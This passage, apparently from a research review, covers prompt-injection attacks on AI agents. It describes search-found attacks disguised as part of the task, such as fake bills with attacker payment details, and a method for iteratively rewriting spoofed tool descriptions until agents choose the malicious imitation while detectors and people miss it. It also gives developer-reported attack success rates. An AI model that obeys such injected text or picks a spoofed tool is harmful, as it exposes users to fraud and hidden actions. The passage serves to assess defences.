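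The search also found different attacks for different models. Against Qwen3-4B, a message disguised as an urgent system override often worked on the first try. GPT-5 mostly ignored those messages. The attacks that succeeded against it looked like part of its task, such as a bill with the attacker's payment details, or a notice that the agent had to delete a file before it could create a calendar event. The fake bill resembles the on-topic attacks that Gong and colleagues found to be a weakness of Meta-SecAlign. If researchers had held out only override messages for testing, GPT-5 would have passed despite being vulnerable to these other attacks.

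GPT-5 often avoided the attack by asking the user a question before acting, even when the injection included an instruction not to ask. *Learning to Inject* reports the same behaviour in Claude Haiku 4.5. Asking is a good defence because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack, but these benchmarks have no user to answer, so they can't measure how often people would approve the attacker's request.

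Attacks found by search can fail on new kinds of tasks. The general-purpose attacks on GPT-5 came from office, banking and chat tasks, and when Hofer and colleagues tried them on travel tasks, none succeeded. This should matter to an attacker who poisons a tool description, who must write the text before knowing what any user will ask.

### Searching for better tool descriptions

*Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) applied this kind of search to tool definitions. The attacker offers a tool that imitates a legitimate one and wants the agent to choose the imitation, whose code can then do harm that the agent never sees. *MCP-ITP* instead searched for descriptions that redirect the agent to another tool.

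The search starts with ten rewrites of the legitimate tool's description, eight of which include a phrase urging the model to choose the tool. A stand-in agent, Llama 3.3 70B, receives a request and a list of tools, and chooses the legitimate tool, the imitation, another tool or none. A second model then rewrites the description using the outcome, a score for how natural the text reads, and examples of descriptions that worked and failed. It makes large changes until a description works, then smaller ones. The search takes about four and a half minutes per task.

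The stand-in agent chose the imitation about 88% of the time when it had ten tools to choose from. The researchers then tried the same descriptions on models not used in the search. GPT-5 chose the imitation 92% of the time on one benchmark and 90% on the other. These figures overstate the effect, since an agent choosing at random between two equivalent tools would pick the imitation half the time, but the effect is still large.

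The five targets were GPT-5, three Qwen models and Llama 3.3 70B. None had a dedicated injection defence such as SecAlign, and GPT-5 is the only one that these researchers or Yin and colleagues credit with defences against injection. The experiment therefore can't establish how much training like SecAlign's would help. There is reason to expect little, because a persuasive description of a database tool contains no order that conflicts with the user's request. Five detectors flagged at most 4.25% of the descriptions on one benchmark, and people rated them about as suspicious as genuine ones.

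These descriptions carried over to GPT-5 far better than Hofer and colleagues' strings of odd tokens did. A likely reason is that they are ordinary prose and the model can follow them by doing something it is supposed to do anyway. If so, an attacker who writes tool descriptions may not need access to the target model, and limits on repeated attempts would offer no protection. The weather attack also requires the agent to add an advertisement to the user's mail, and *Spoofing the Toolbox* did not test instructions of that kind.

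### What developers report

The models in the competition date from 2025, and developers report much better results for newer ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a general injection test by Gray Swan, ASR within 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

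Zero failures out of 129 is an excellent result, though it is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% across similar scenarios. The 2.0% is in some ways more impressive because it accounts for repeated attempts. It isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.5's 33.6% after ten attempts, since Gray Swan may have changed the test in between.

Digital Applied (2026) cites a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5, released in June, in coding tasks with 200 attempts at each scenario. The rate for Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is very hard to attack, but if it is the share of single attempts that worked, 200 independent attempts at each scenario would break 56% of the scenarios. A review of the system card for the next version, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports that resistance to indirect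 injection improved.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports how often OpenAI's trained attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.6. On the largest version, Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks, which come in the user's message, succeeded. Indirect attacks, which reach the model through material such as emails, web pages, files and tool responses, succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often, so a developer who had tested only the user's message would have missed nearly all of the problem. The success rates for indirect attacks on the smaller versions, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%.

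Google's models have also improved. When Dziemian and colleagues ran their collection of attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks were collected before that test, so the 16% doesn't measure how well Gemini 3 Pro would resist attacks developed against it.

Readers can't treat any of these results as evidence of transfer without knowing which attacks the developer kept out of training. The scores for Anthropic's models don't show whether transfer occurred. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, so the TechRepublic figures measure resistance to an attacker whose methods were used in its training. Developers could disclose more. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training. The same information about injection tests would help, as would results for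 attacks in tool definitions, which none of these reported figures covers.
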